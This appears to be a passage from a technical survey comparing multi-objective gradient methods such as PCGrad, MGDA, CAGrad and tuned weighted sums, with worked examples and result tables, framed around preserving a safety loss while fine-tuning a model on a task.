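Yu and colleagues randomize the order of the projections so that no objective has a systematic advantage. On a benchmark of 50 robot tasks, they found that this worked much better than a fixed order. Liu and colleagues argue that the importance of random order suggests that removing the conflicting part of each gradient may not always be right. They add that PCGrad has no clear optimization objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

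An appendix extends the convex result to any number of losses, but only by assuming that the cosine between PCGrad's update and the plain sum is at least ½, which the algorithm does not ensure. The proof also assumes that PCGrad's update is at most as long as the plain sum. This is false in the two-parameter example, where the update has length 3.74 and the plain sum 3.49, though a smaller step size would fix this part of the proof. The stall that the appendix describes, in which every pair of gradients points in opposite directions, cannot happen with three nonzero gradients, because if two of them point opposite to the third, they point in the same direction as each other.

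### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on image recognition and on reinforcement learning. In most of the image experiments they added it to an existing network design for several tasks. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and measure | Compared with | Without PCGrad | With PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 as 20 tasks, accuracy (higher is better) | Routing network | 74.7% | 77.5% |
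| CelebA, 40 facial attributes, error (lower is better) | Sener and Koltun's method | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| NYUv2 indoor scenes, segmentation score (higher is better) | MTAN, an attention-based network | 17.67 | 20.17 |
| CityScapes street scenes, depth error (lower is better) | MTAN | 0.0144 | 0.0171 |

On its own, without the routing network, PCGrad reached 71% on CIFAR-100. Separate networks for each task reached 67.7%.

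The gains in reinforcement learning were much larger. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, one network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Without PCGrad, the same algorithm learned fewer than half the tasks in either benchmark. Agents trained separately on each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger one. Yu and colleagues also tested versions that kept only PCGrad's change to the update's direction or only its change to the update's length. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the length-only version did much worse.

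The image results do not fit the tragic triad explanation especially well. On NYUv2, PCGrad lowered the training losses no faster than ordinary training, but reached a lower validation loss on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues describe this as regularization rather than better optimization and suggest that supervised and reinforcement learning may pose different problems.

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper by Yu and colleagues after four reviewers assessed it. One thought the assumption of convex losses was probably too strong, and questioned how useful PCGrad was alone, because it did worse than the routing network. Two wanted more evidence that conflict was common in real training. After the rebuttal, one of them still felt that a single figure gave "an impression of cherry-picking" and that the main experiments lacked important baselines. The experiments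 also did not compare PCGrad with a weighted sum with tuned weights, and this omission became the main criticism in later work.

### Gradient Vaccine: a target above zero

PCGrad does nothing when the cosine is positive, even if two objectives normally agree much more than they do at that step. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, noticed this in translation models, where many pairs of languages have positive cosines throughout training and PCGrad rarely acts. Their method sets a target cosine c\* for each pair of objectives. When the current cosine c is below the target, it replaces gᵢ with

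gᵢ + (|gᵢ| / |gⱼ|) × [c\* √(1 − c²) − c √(1 − c\*²)] / √(1 − c\*²) × gⱼ.

The new gradient has a cosine of c\* with gⱼ. Setting c\* to zero gives PCGrad's projection. In the two-parameter example, PCGrad adds 2.4 g₂ to the task gradient. With a target cosine of 0.6, Gradient Vaccine adds 4.8 g₂, so the task gradient becomes (1.12, 3.84).

Wang and colleagues set the target for each pair of objectives and each layer to a moving average of past cosines, rather than choosing it by hand. The average starts at zero and covers roughly the last 100 steps. The method therefore acts when two objectives' gradients are less aligned than usual.

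To learn how much gradients normally agree, Wang and colleagues trained models with 375 million parameters to translate between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 steps, they compared the language pairs' gradients on the same 3,000 sentences, which were available in all the languages. Related languages had similar gradients, and the cosine similarities clustered by language family. Gradients agreed more for translation into English than out of it. Agreement also changed differently across the model. During training, the gradients for French and Hindi went from agreement to conflict in one decoder layer, while the reverse happened in the matching encoder layer. Training with smaller batches gave lower cosine similarities, as one would expect from batch noise.

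They also trained English-to-French translation alongside one other language at a time. The French translations were better when the other language's gradients were more similar to those for French. This supports the cosine as a predictor more than the *ForkMerge* results did, but how closely the languages are related could explain both the similar gradients and the better translations.

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used four languages and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations:

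| Method | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 22.48 | 25.61 |
| PCGrad on the whole model | 22.65 | 25.79 |
| PCGrad layer by layer | 22.87 | 25.93 |
| Gradient Vaccine on the whole model | 23.30 | 25.99 |
| Gradient Vaccine layer by layer | 23.89 | 26.34 |

PCGrad barely improved on ordinary training. Gradient Vaccine did better both into and out of English, and applying either method layer by layer helped. Using a fixed target of 0.5 for every pair scored only 22.99 for translation from English, so adapting the target seems to matter. On the 25-language dataset, Gradient Vaccine raised the average score for translation into English from 26.71 to 27.21. But Wang and colleagues chose its layers, languages and averaging rate by a search on the four-language dataset, and they don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the smaller differences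 are uncertain. Joint training still did worse than a separate model for English to French, scoring 39.27 against 41.80.

Gradient Vaccine's moving-average target would be a poor choice for safety. If harmful data keeps the cosine between the task and safety gradients near −0.16, the target will settle near −0.16 too. Gradient Vaccine would then leave the gradients unchanged at a step with a cosine of −0.1, and correct a step at −0.3 only as far as −0.16. PCGrad would remove the conflict in both cases. To use Gradient Vaccine for safety, a developer would need to keep the target from falling below zero.

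## Finding one direction that improves every objective: MGDA, CAGrad and later methods

With three or more objectives, PCGrad can raise one of the losses, because a later projection can undo an earlier one. MGDA (multiple-gradient descent algorithm) uses all the gradients at once. With any number of objectives, its update lowers every loss if any direction does, but progress is often very slow. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) weakens this guarantee to keep its update close to the average gradient.

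### MGDA: the shortest combination of the gradients

At each step, MGDA finds the nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to one and make the vector d = Σ λᵢ gᵢ as short as possible. It then subtracts h d from the parameters. With two objectives, *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* gives the weight on g₁ as

λ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²,

set to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

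In the two-parameter example, with task gradient (4, 0) and safety gradient (−0.6, 0.8), the task weight is 3.4 / 21.8 = 0.156. The update is (0.117, 0.675), and its inner product with both gradients is 0.47. A step size of 0.01 therefore lowers each loss by 0.0047.

The two improvements are equal because d is the shortest combination. Suppose one moves from d a small fraction t of the way towards gᵢ. The result is still a convex combination of the gradients, so it can't be shorter than d. Its squared length is

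|d|² + 2t d · (gᵢ − d) + t² |gᵢ − d|².

For small t, the last term is negligible, so d · (gᵢ − d) can't be negative, which means gᵢ · d is at least |d|². *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, 2026) uses the same argument. If gᵢ has a positive weight, we can move away from gᵢ as well as towards it, so gᵢ · d must equal |d|². Every objective with a positive weight therefore improves equally to first order, and any objective with zero weight improves at least as much. Among all vectors of a given length, MGDA's has the largest worst-case improvement.

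MGDA also finds the direction that improves all three objectives in the three-gradient example where PCGrad raised a loss. Its weights are 6/41, 21/41 and 14/41, which give the update (1, 2, 6) / 41.

There is no such simple formula for many objectives. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun) uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves the current combination of gradients towards one of them and uses the two-gradient formula to decide how far.

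### Why small gradients dominate

The MGDA update is never longer than the shortest gradient, because each gradient is one of the convex combinations that MGDA chooses from. When two gradients are at right angles, their weights are inversely proportional to their squared lengths. If their lengths are 4 and 1, the shorter gradient gets 16/17 of the weight.

If the developer divides the safety loss by ten, its gradient shrinks to (−0.06, 0.08) and the task weight falls from 0.156 to 0.015. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step then lowers the task loss by only 0.00006, compared with 0.16 for a step along the task gradient alone. A higher learning rate would lengthen the step but would not change the weights on the two gradients.

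A model that is already safe has a small safety gradient, and with SafeGrad's default safety loss that gradient is exactly zero when fine-tuning starts. MGDA would then give all the weight to safety, so the update would be zero and the model would never start to train.

### Where MGDA stops

MGDA's update is zero at every Pareto-stationary point, so training stops at the first one it reaches. For example, if a model has one parameter x and the losses x² and (x − 1)², every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Starting from −2, MGDA settles at 0, where the first loss is at its minimum. Starting from 3, it settles at 1, and starting from 0.3, it does not move. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses reaches 0.5 from any starting point.

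If x² is the safety loss, a model that starts at 0 never learns the task, and one that starts at 1 stays unsafe, because making it safer would worsen the task loss. MGDA gives safety no priority over the task, and the balance between them depends on where training begins.

### Batch noise biases the weights

As with PCGrad, the guarantee applies only to exact gradients. MGDA's weights are a nonlinear function of the same noisy batch gradients they multiply, so the average of many batch updates differs from the full-gradient update.

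In an extreme case, the bias can reverse the average update. Suppose a one-parameter model has two losses, each with a true gradient of 0.1. On each batch, each measured gradient is −1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, independently of the other. MGDA's update is −1 when both are −1 (81% of steps), zero when the signs differ (18%) and 10 when both are 10 (1%). The average update is −0.71, so training tends to move the wrong way and raise both losses. Using the plain average of the two gradients would give the correct average update of 0.1.

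Noise also shifts the balance between objectives, because it makes gradients longer and MGDA gives longer gradients less weight. Suppose the true task and safety gradients are equally long and at right angles, but the signal share is 0.5 for the task and 0.1 for safety. The measured squared length of the safety gradient is then five times that of the task gradient, and safety gets about 17% of the weight instead of 50%. A small safety batch would therefore reduce the weight on safety, probably without the developer noticing.

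*The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) identified the bias and proved convergence for convex losses, provided that the bias stays within a limit. Growing the batch in proportion to the step number is one way to meet such a condition, but the batch at step 1,000 is then 1,000 times the size of the first. Later methods keep the batch size fixed:

- CR-MOGM averages the weights over time. As *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) explains, it uses β times the previous weights plus 1 − β times the new ones. With β close to 1, the weights depend little on the current batch.
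- MoCo, from *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, keeps a moving average of each objective's gradient and uses these averages for both the weights and the update. It has to store an extra vector as long as the gradient for each objective.
- MoDo, from *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023), adjusts the weights by a small step each time, using inner products between gradients from two independent batches. With a single batch, the squared length of the noise would inflate each gradient's inner product with itself.

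*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* also tested several methods on a two-loss toy problem with Gaussian noise added to the gradients. From some of the three starting points, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all failed to reach the Pareto front, while MoCo reached it from all three.

The proven convergence rates of these methods are hard to compare. Chen shows that MGDA with growing batches approaches Pareto stationarity at a rate of about 1/T after T steps, compared with an earlier bound of about 1/T^(1/4). The proof uses the fact that noise can turn the MGDA update sharply but can't change its length by more than the size of the noise. ChatGPT produced the initial proof strategy, which Chen checked and reorganized. Because the batches grow, T steps use about T² examples, so the rate per example is no better than the 1/√T that Chen lists for MoCo with fixed batches. Huang and Chen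 (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, list a slower rate for MoCo, 1/T^(1/10), because they cite a different theorem with different assumptions.

Removing the bias may not produce a better model. Chen and colleagues used MoDo to study generalization to new data. When the step size for the objectives' weights is zero, MoDo is ordinary training with fixed weights, and when it is large, MoDo behaves like MGDA. Their theory suggests that following the conflict-avoiding direction closely can make a model generalize worse. Huang and Chen's experiments on Office-Home, a set of images in four visual styles, are consistent with this. Average performance loss was 7.4% for MGDA without batch noise, 4.4% for MGDA with ordinary stochastic gradients, and 4.6% for fixed weights, though the fixed-weight result varied a lot between runs. Poor generalization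 would matter for safety if the trusted set contained only 100 prompts, because the model must also refuse many requests outside that set.

### CAGrad: the best update near the average gradient

CAGrad looks for an update close to the average gradient g₀ that does as much as possible for the worst-off objective. Liu and colleagues define it as the vector d that solves

maximize minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c |g₀|.

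The update must lie in a ball around g₀, and the developer sets the ball's radius through c.

Solving this directly would mean searching over as many numbers as the model has parameters. The dual problem has only one unknown per objective. The smallest of the inner products gᵢ · d equals the smallest value of g_w · d over all convex combinations g_w = Σ wᵢ gᵢ. The problem is convex, so one can swap the maximum over d and the minimum over w without changing the answer. For a fixed w, the best d starts at g₀ and goes as far as the ball allows in the direction of g_w:

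d = g₀ + c |g₀| g_w / |g_w|.

What remains is to choose the weights w that minimize

g_w · g₀ + c |g₀| |g_w|.

In the example, g₀ is (1.7, 0.4) and has length 1.746, so with c = 0.5 the radius is 0.873. The dual puts all its weight on safety, and the update is g₀ + 0.873 g₂ = (1.176, 1.099). Its inner products with the task and safety gradients are 4.70 and 0.17. CAGrad therefore keeps most of the plain average's task improvement, and the safety loss falls slightly instead of rising.

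With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss. As c grows, g₀ matters less and the direction approaches MGDA's. The library LibMTL sets c to 0.5 by default and divides the update by 1 + c², which shortens it without changing its direction. A later version for preference training of language models also clips the correction.

For any c below 1, CAGrad can raise a loss if the gradients conflict strongly enough. The minimum of the dual equals the smallest improvement among the objectives, so all losses fall only if every g_w has a cosine with g₀ above −c. In the example, the safety gradient has a cosine of −0.40 with the average, so c must exceed 0.40. With c = 0.2, the safety loss would still rise, about half as fast as under the plain average. A developer who uses CAGrad to protect safety should check the sign of g₂ · d during training.

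The lengths in the dual make the weights hard to estimate from batches without bias. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) replaces the ball constraint with a reward for agreement with g₀. Its method, SDMGrad, uses the update g_w + ρ g₀ and chooses w to make this vector as short as possible. Setting ρ to zero gives MGDA, and a large ρ gives ordinary training. The squared length involves only inner products, which two independent batches can estimate without bias, as in MoDo. With exact gradients and ρ = 1, the example's update is (1.1, 1.2), which lowers both losses.

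### Where CAGrad converges

Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss L₀, meaning a point where its gradient g₀ is zero. Let H be an upper limit on the curvature of the losses and L₀\* a lower bound on the average loss. With exact gradients and a step size h of at most 1/H, the squared lengths of g₀ over the whole run satisfy

Σ |g₀|² ≤ 2 (L₀ at the start − L₀\*) / (h (1 − c²)).

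The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so g₀ must shrink towards zero. The proof shows that each step lowers the average loss by at least ½ h (|g₀|² − |d − g₀|²), which is at least ½ h (1 − c²) |g₀|² because CAGrad keeps |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|. The right-hand side is a third larger at c = 0.5 than at c = 0, and about five times as large at c = 0.9. When c is 1 or more, the theorem guarantees only that the points where CAGrad can stop are Pareto-stationary.

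For c below 1, CAGrad's limit points are therefore stationary points of the average loss, as they are for plain gradient descent. If the average loss is convex and has a single minimum, both methods end at the same model, so neither gives a safer result. Any gain from CAGrad has to come from the path it takes, which might get through a difficult region faster, lead to a different stationary point, or give a better balance if the developer stops training early. In Liu and colleagues' toy problem, ordinary training with the Adam optimizer got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad reached the minimum of the average loss from all five.

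CAGrad's convergence to the average loss also limits how well it can protect safety. If the fully trained model has a higher safety loss than the original one, the safety loss must rise at some point during training. To make the final model safer, the developer has to give safety more weight in g₀. The theorem still applies after this change, because its proof works for any main objective with gradient g₀.

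### CAGrad's original results

Liu and colleagues tested CAGrad in 2021 on image recognition, simulated robot tasks and learning from few labels. The table gives their main results. For the indoor and street scenes, the score is the average percentage by which a method falls short of a separate network trained for each task.

| Benchmark | Without these methods | MGDA | PCGrad | CAGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
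| NYUv2 indoor scenes, shortfall (lower is better) | 5.59% | 1.38% | 3.97% | 0.20% |
| CityScapes street scenes, shortfall (lower is better) | 22.60% | 44.14% | 18.29% | 11.64% |
| Meta-World, 10 robot tasks, success rate | 49% | not tested | 72% | 83% |
| Meta-World, 50 robot tasks, success rate | 36% | not tested | 50% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, accuracy | 67.05% | 49.27% | 67.49% | 68.25% |

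CAGrad has the best score in every row, but on the robot tasks it did worse than separate agents (90% and 74%) and CARE, a method that also uses written task descriptions (84% and 54%). PCGrad's 72% on ten tasks is well below the result in its original paper, where it learned all ten. Liu and colleagues tried several values of c on the image and robot benchmarks and kept the best, which gives CAGrad a small advantage over methods without such a setting.

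MGDA can strongly favour one objective over the others. On NYUv2, it was the best joint method at predicting surface orientation and the worst at segmentation and depth. Its average still looks good because five of the nine measures concern surface orientation. On CIFAR-10, it neglected the main classification task in favour of the two auxiliary losses.

The loss weights mattered about as much as the update rule. With uncertainty weighting, which adjusts them during training, the shortfall of ordinary joint training dropped to 0.75% on NYUv2 and 9.48% on CityScapes. The CityScapes shortfall was smaller than CAGrad's with equal weights. When all three methods used uncertainty weighting on CityScapes, PCGrad had the smallest shortfall, at 7.26%.

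### Nash-MTL, IMTL, Aligned-MTL and FAMO

Nash-MTL removes MGDA's dependence on the scale of each loss. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe it as a bargaining game in which each objective is a player whose payoff is gᵢ · d. The solution maximizes the product of the payoffs for a given length of d. Multiplying one loss by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best direction stays the same. The weights satisfy λᵢ (gᵢ · d) = 1, so objectives that improve less get more weight. In the example, the update points along (0.32, 0.64), with 80% of the weight on safety. FairGrad generalizes the condition to gᵢ · d = λᵢ^(−1/γ). Setting γ = 1 gives Nash-MTL. As γ approaches zero, the weights become equal, and with a large γ, the improvements become nearly equal, as in MGDA.

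IMTL (impartial multi-task learning) also deals with gradients of very different lengths. Liu and colleagues describe its gradient rule, IMTL-G, as looking for an update whose projections onto all the gradients are equal, so the length of each gradient has no effect on the direction. With two objectives, IMTL-G and Nash-MTL both choose the direction halfway between the gradients. With more objectives, they can differ. For example, including the same safety loss twice alongside a task loss would shift Nash-MTL's direction further towards safety but would not shift IMTL-G's.

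Aligned-MTL is meant to make training more stable when one gradient is much longer than the others or when they nearly cancel. *MAdam* (2026) summarizes it as rebalancing the gradients along the eigenvectors of their matrix of inner products. This makes the gradients equally long and at right angles to each other, and the developer then combines them with chosen weights. In the example, any safety weight between about 0.36 and 0.89 lowers both original losses, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for a plain weighted sum. The wider range gives the developer more room for error, but a safety weight that is too low can still raise the safety loss.

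FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimization) avoids computing a separate gradient for every objective by training on one weighted combination of the logarithms of the losses. After each step, it gives more weight to the losses that have fallen least relative to their size. By the first-order rule, the fall in loss i is about h (gᵢ · d), so the loss values contain much of the information that the other methods get from separate gradients. Because FAMO uses relative changes, a rise in the safety loss from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise in the task loss from 1 to 2.

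All of these rules can be compared at a single point except FAMO, whose weights depend on earlier steps. The table shows how fast each loss in the example falls per unit of distance moved, so the length of the updates doesn't affect the comparison.

| Method | Safety's share of the weight | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | 3.89 | −0.40 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 73% | 2.92 | 0.11 |
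| PCGrad | 75% | 2.74 | 0.17 |
| Aligned-MTL, equal weights | 77% | 2.46 | 0.26 |
| Nash-MTL and IMTL-G | 80% | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| MGDA | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Every method in the table except the plain average differs from a fixed weighted sum only in that it recalculates safety's share of the weight at every step.

### General-purpose methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent general-purpose work concerns noise in gradient estimates. *STIMULUS* (2025) updates its estimate of each gradient from step to step and periodically corrects it with a gradient computed over all the data. Versions with adaptive batches reduce the need for these full passes. A full pass takes a lot of compute on a large dataset but would take little on a safety set of 100 prompts.

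Huang and Chen propose MoRe, which switches between MGDA and fixed weights. With two objectives, it uses MGDA when ½ |g₁ − g₂|² is above a threshold and fixed weights otherwise, because noise can change MGDA's weights sharply when the gradients nearly coincide. When safety and task gradients conflict, they are far apart unless both are short, so MoRe would mostly use ordinary MGDA and have the same weaknesses.

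*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies MGDA separately to groups of parameters in a language model. Within each group, the update has a nonnegative inner product with every objective's gradient, so the full update does too. But smaller groups make it easier for training to stall. If each of the two parameters in the example formed its own group, the two objectives' gradients would be 4 and −0.6 in the first group, and 0 and 0.8 in the second. MGDA's update would be zero in both groups, although the full model could still improve on both objectives.

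*Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (2025) studies the opposite case, where the objectives largely agree. Its method chooses weights that use this agreement to speed up training. Such methods could suit a developer who measures little conflict between safety and the task, but they are not designed to protect safety when they conflict.

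## Comparing with a well-tuned weighted sum

With two objectives, PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad all move the parameters along a weighted sum of the task and safety gradients. One-way projection methods such as SafeGrad, which alter only the task gradient, do the same. All these methods choose new weights at every step, whereas ordinary training on a weighted sum keeps the weights fixed. In the largest comparisons, the changing weights mostly did not give a better model than the best fixed weights.

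### Every rule as a choice of weights

With two objectives, each method's update has the form a g₁ + b g₂, where a and b are nonnegative. Projection fits this form because it only adds a positive multiple of one gradient to the other. The ratio b/a determines the update's direction.

The table gives this ratio of safety weight to task weight in three cases. The first is the running example, with a task gradient of (4, 0) and a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). The second is the same except that the task gradient is smaller, at (1, 0). The third has the original task gradient but a safety gradient of (0.6, 0.8), so the two gradients don't conflict.

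| Method | Running example | Shorter task gradient | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.75 | 1 | 3.33 |
| PCGrad | 2.96 | 1 | 1 |
| One-way projection plus the safety gradient | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| MGDA | 5.4 | 1 | safety only |

In the running example, any ratio between 2.4 and 6.7 lowers both losses, so a developer who had fixed the ratio at 3 would get almost the same direction as PCGrad. Once the task gradient has shrunk, the range becomes 0.6 to 1.7. The fixed ratio of 3 now raises the task loss, while every method in the table stays within the range. This is the argument for changing the weights during training, but a loss that rises at one step can fall again later, and developers care about the final model.

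*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) extends the result for PCGrad to any number of objectives. PCGrad multiplies each gradient gᵢ by one plus a contribution from every other objective j, and each contribution lies between 0 and |gⱼ| / |gᵢ|. With three or more objectives, the contributions depend on the random order of the projections, so the weights are partly random. When there are many objectives, IMTL can produce negative weights, which push the model away from the objectives they apply to. In the paper's experiments on simulated robot tasks, up to half of IMTL's weights were negative, and every IMTL run crashed.

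### Equal weights with ordinary regularization

Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had compared their methods with a poorly tuned baseline. They trained networks on the equally weighted sum of the losses, with the usual precautions against overfitting, which were dropout (randomly switching off units during training), a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping. They compared this with PCGrad, MGDA, IMTL, GradDrop and random loss weighting. GradDrop randomly masks entries of the gradients to reduce disagreements in sign. Random loss weighting draws new weights at each step without looking at the gradients.

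On the two larger image datasets they tuned the penalty separately for each method. They chose models on validation data and reported results on test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results. These are the test results:

| Method | Two overlapping digits, accuracy | CelebA, 40 facial attributes, accuracy | CityScapes, segmentation score | CityScapes, depth error (lower is better) |
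|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 94.76% | 90.90% | 70.12 | 0.0130 |
| PCGrad | 94.79% | 90.93% | 70.25 | 0.0129 |
| MGDA | 94.78% | 90.22% | 69.99 | 0.0142 |
| IMTL | 94.87% | 90.93% | 69.67 | 0.0128 |
| GradDrop | 93.47% | 90.98% | 70.24 | 0.0129 |
| Random weights | 94.30% | 90.99% | 70.37 | 0.0131 |

Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but MGDA is clearly worse than the plain sum on CelebA and on depth. The CelebA results come from only three runs per method, compared with ten for the digit results, so the overlap on CelebA is weak evidence that the methods are equal. Even so, no method in the table beats the plain sum by enough to justify much extra work. Random weights do about as well as the methods that examine the gradients, which counts somewhat against the theory that removing conflict is what helps.

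PCGrad's best result in its original paper was on the Meta-World robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues trained on these tasks with the plain sum, adding a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large parameters, and rewards normalized for each task. The plain sum then did as well as the other methods on the ten-task benchmark. On the 50-task benchmark, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Kurin and colleagues believe the baseline in the PCGrad paper did badly because it lacked the reward normalization.

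Kurin and colleagues also offer a partial explanation, that the special methods act as regularizers. When they trained on CelebA without dropout or the weight penalty, the plain sum overfitted first. The other methods overfitted later, much as a plain sum with a penalty does, but early stopping was enough for the plain sum to match their best accuracy. MGDA and IMTL also finished with a larger gradient of the total loss, so they had not fully minimized it. This is expected of MGDA, which can stop at any Pareto-stationary point. A version of GradDrop that masks gradient entries without regard to their signs closely matched the original, so GradDrop's effect on CelebA doesn't seem to depend on sign conflicts.

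### Tracing the whole trade-off

Equal weights are only one choice, and a method can look better than them just because it favours the objective the benchmark rewards. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) therefore traced the full range of trade-offs that fixed weights can achieve and checked whether other methods did better.

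Their main experiments trained one model to translate from English into both French and a second language. The second language was Chinese (26 million training examples), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (0.6 million), compared with 41 million examples for French. They used a small model, with 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete for capacity. They weighted the two languages by varying the share of French examples in each batch from 10% to 90%, in steps of ten percentage points. They tried six learning rates at each share, for a total of 54 models per curve. They also tuned the learning rates of MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, GradNorm (which adjusts the loss weights to balance gradient lengths) and random weighting. Within each language pair, they trained every model for the same number of steps.

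With Chinese or German as the second language, every method's results fell on the trade-off curve obtained with fixed weights. The results were at different points on the curve, so the methods' ranking depended on how much each language counted toward the score. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but did worse than PCGrad when the languages counted equally. Xin and colleagues also recorded the weights that PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL used during training. In most runs these weights hardly changed, so using the methods was much like training with fixed weights, except that the method set the weights instead of a person.

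The Romanian results are harder to reconcile with the regularization theory. On the training data, the special methods again fell on the fixed-weight curve. On test data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results for both languages, while the special methods settled near equal weights and generalized significantly worse. According to Xin and colleagues, test results here depended mainly on how strongly training regularized the language with little data. If so, the special methods did not supply the regularization needed.

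Xin and colleagues also disagree with Kurin and colleagues that equal weights are good enough. On CityScapes, where the segmentation loss is about ten times the depth loss, most of the best models were trained with less than 20% of the weight on segmentation, and the special methods did significantly worse than the tuned sum. A safety loss can also be much smaller or larger than a task loss, so equal weights are a poor default baseline.

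Careless tuning can easily produce a difference that looks like progress. When Xin and colleagues simulated studies that try only three widely spaced learning rates, the best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of rates as with the random seed. A margin of error based only on repeated seeds is therefore far too small. The effect also appears in their survey of published CelebA results, where the error of the equal-weight baseline ranges from 8.71% to 9.99% across papers. Within each of the four papers that tested both the weighted sum and PCGrad, the two differed by at most 0.12 points. In Xin and colleagues' own experiments, reporting validation error instead of test error made the weighted sum look half a point better, about twice the gain that Yu and colleagues reported for PCGrad on CelebA.

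### The cost of finding good weights

The best practical argument for the other methods is that tuning a weighted sum requires a search that takes a lot of computation. With nine candidate values for each weight ratio, two objectives need nine runs, three need 81 and five need 6,561, not counting runs to tune the learning rate. Xin and colleagues trained 589 translation models, each for 12 to 28 hours, and call their grid search computationally prohibitive. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) adds that even an experienced developer can find it very difficult to choose the weights by hand.

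In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) tried to reduce the compute needed to search for loss weights. They used population-based training, which trains several models in parallel with different weights. On DomainNet, a dataset of images in six styles, they trained 12 models. Every five epochs, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best and changed the copies' loss weights slightly at random. They then trained a new model from scratch with the weights they had found. The table shows average accuracy over two seeds for a small network on DomainNet and a larger one on CelebA, whose attributes were grouped into eight tasks. The CelebA search used a variant with eight models and a statistical model to guide the changes in weights.

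| Method | DomainNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78% | 91.23% |
| Weights found by the search | 48.01% | 91.28% |
| CAGrad | 42.82% | 91.27% |
| PCGrad | 42.78% | 91.18% |

The searched weights win clearly on DomainNet. Royer and colleagues point out that methods like CAGrad and PCGrad were not designed for one task across several image styles. They suggest this may be why the gradient methods did worse on DomainNet than two methods that set the weights from the loss values, which reached 44.22% and 45.12%. On CelebA the results are practically tied, and they question whether the benchmark can show a difference between the methods at all.

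The search also lowered accuracy on some DomainNet styles because it ranked models by their average accuracy. Accuracy fell from 46.64% to 45.00% on sketches and from 20.46% to 19.45% on infographics. A developer who ranks models by the average of a task score and a safety score could lose safety in the same way. It would be better to set a minimum safety score and pick the model with the best task score among those that reach it.

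Royer and colleagues also found that the ranking of objective weights changed little between smaller and larger networks of the same family. If this also holds for language models, a developer could search for good weights on a small model and check only a few on the large one. They did not test language models, though, and a small model may lose its safety training more or less easily than a large one.

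They also question correcting conflicts at every step. Models with many conflicts early in training usually performed poorly. Late in training, conflicts often became more common while the loss kept falling, and this didn't harm the final model. The share of conflicting gradients depended much more on learning rate and batch size than on model size.

Whether PCGrad or a search over weights takes longer depends on the number of objectives. On CelebA with 40 separate tasks, Kurin and colleagues found that one epoch of PCGrad took about 35 times as long as one of the plain sum, so a search over 12 sets of weights would take less time than a single PCGrad run. On CityScapes, with two objectives, PCGrad took only 30% longer than the plain sum, so searching even a few weights takes longer than running PCGrad. But with two objectives there is only one ratio to search, which avoids the exponential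 growth in combinations that comes with more objectives.

The extra computation could also go into a larger model. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights on the objectives, ran at about the same speed as the slowed small model and had a better trade-off at every point.

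### Models that no fixed weights can reach

A search over fixed weights can miss Pareto-optimal trade-offs, however many weights it tries. For example, a model might have one parameter x between 0 and 1, a task loss of 1 − x² and a safety loss of 1 − (1 − x)². Increasing x lowers the task loss and raises the safety loss, so every value of x is Pareto optimal. But any weighted sum of the two losses is concave in x, so its minimum is always at x = 0 or x = 1.

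| x | Task loss | Safety loss | Average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

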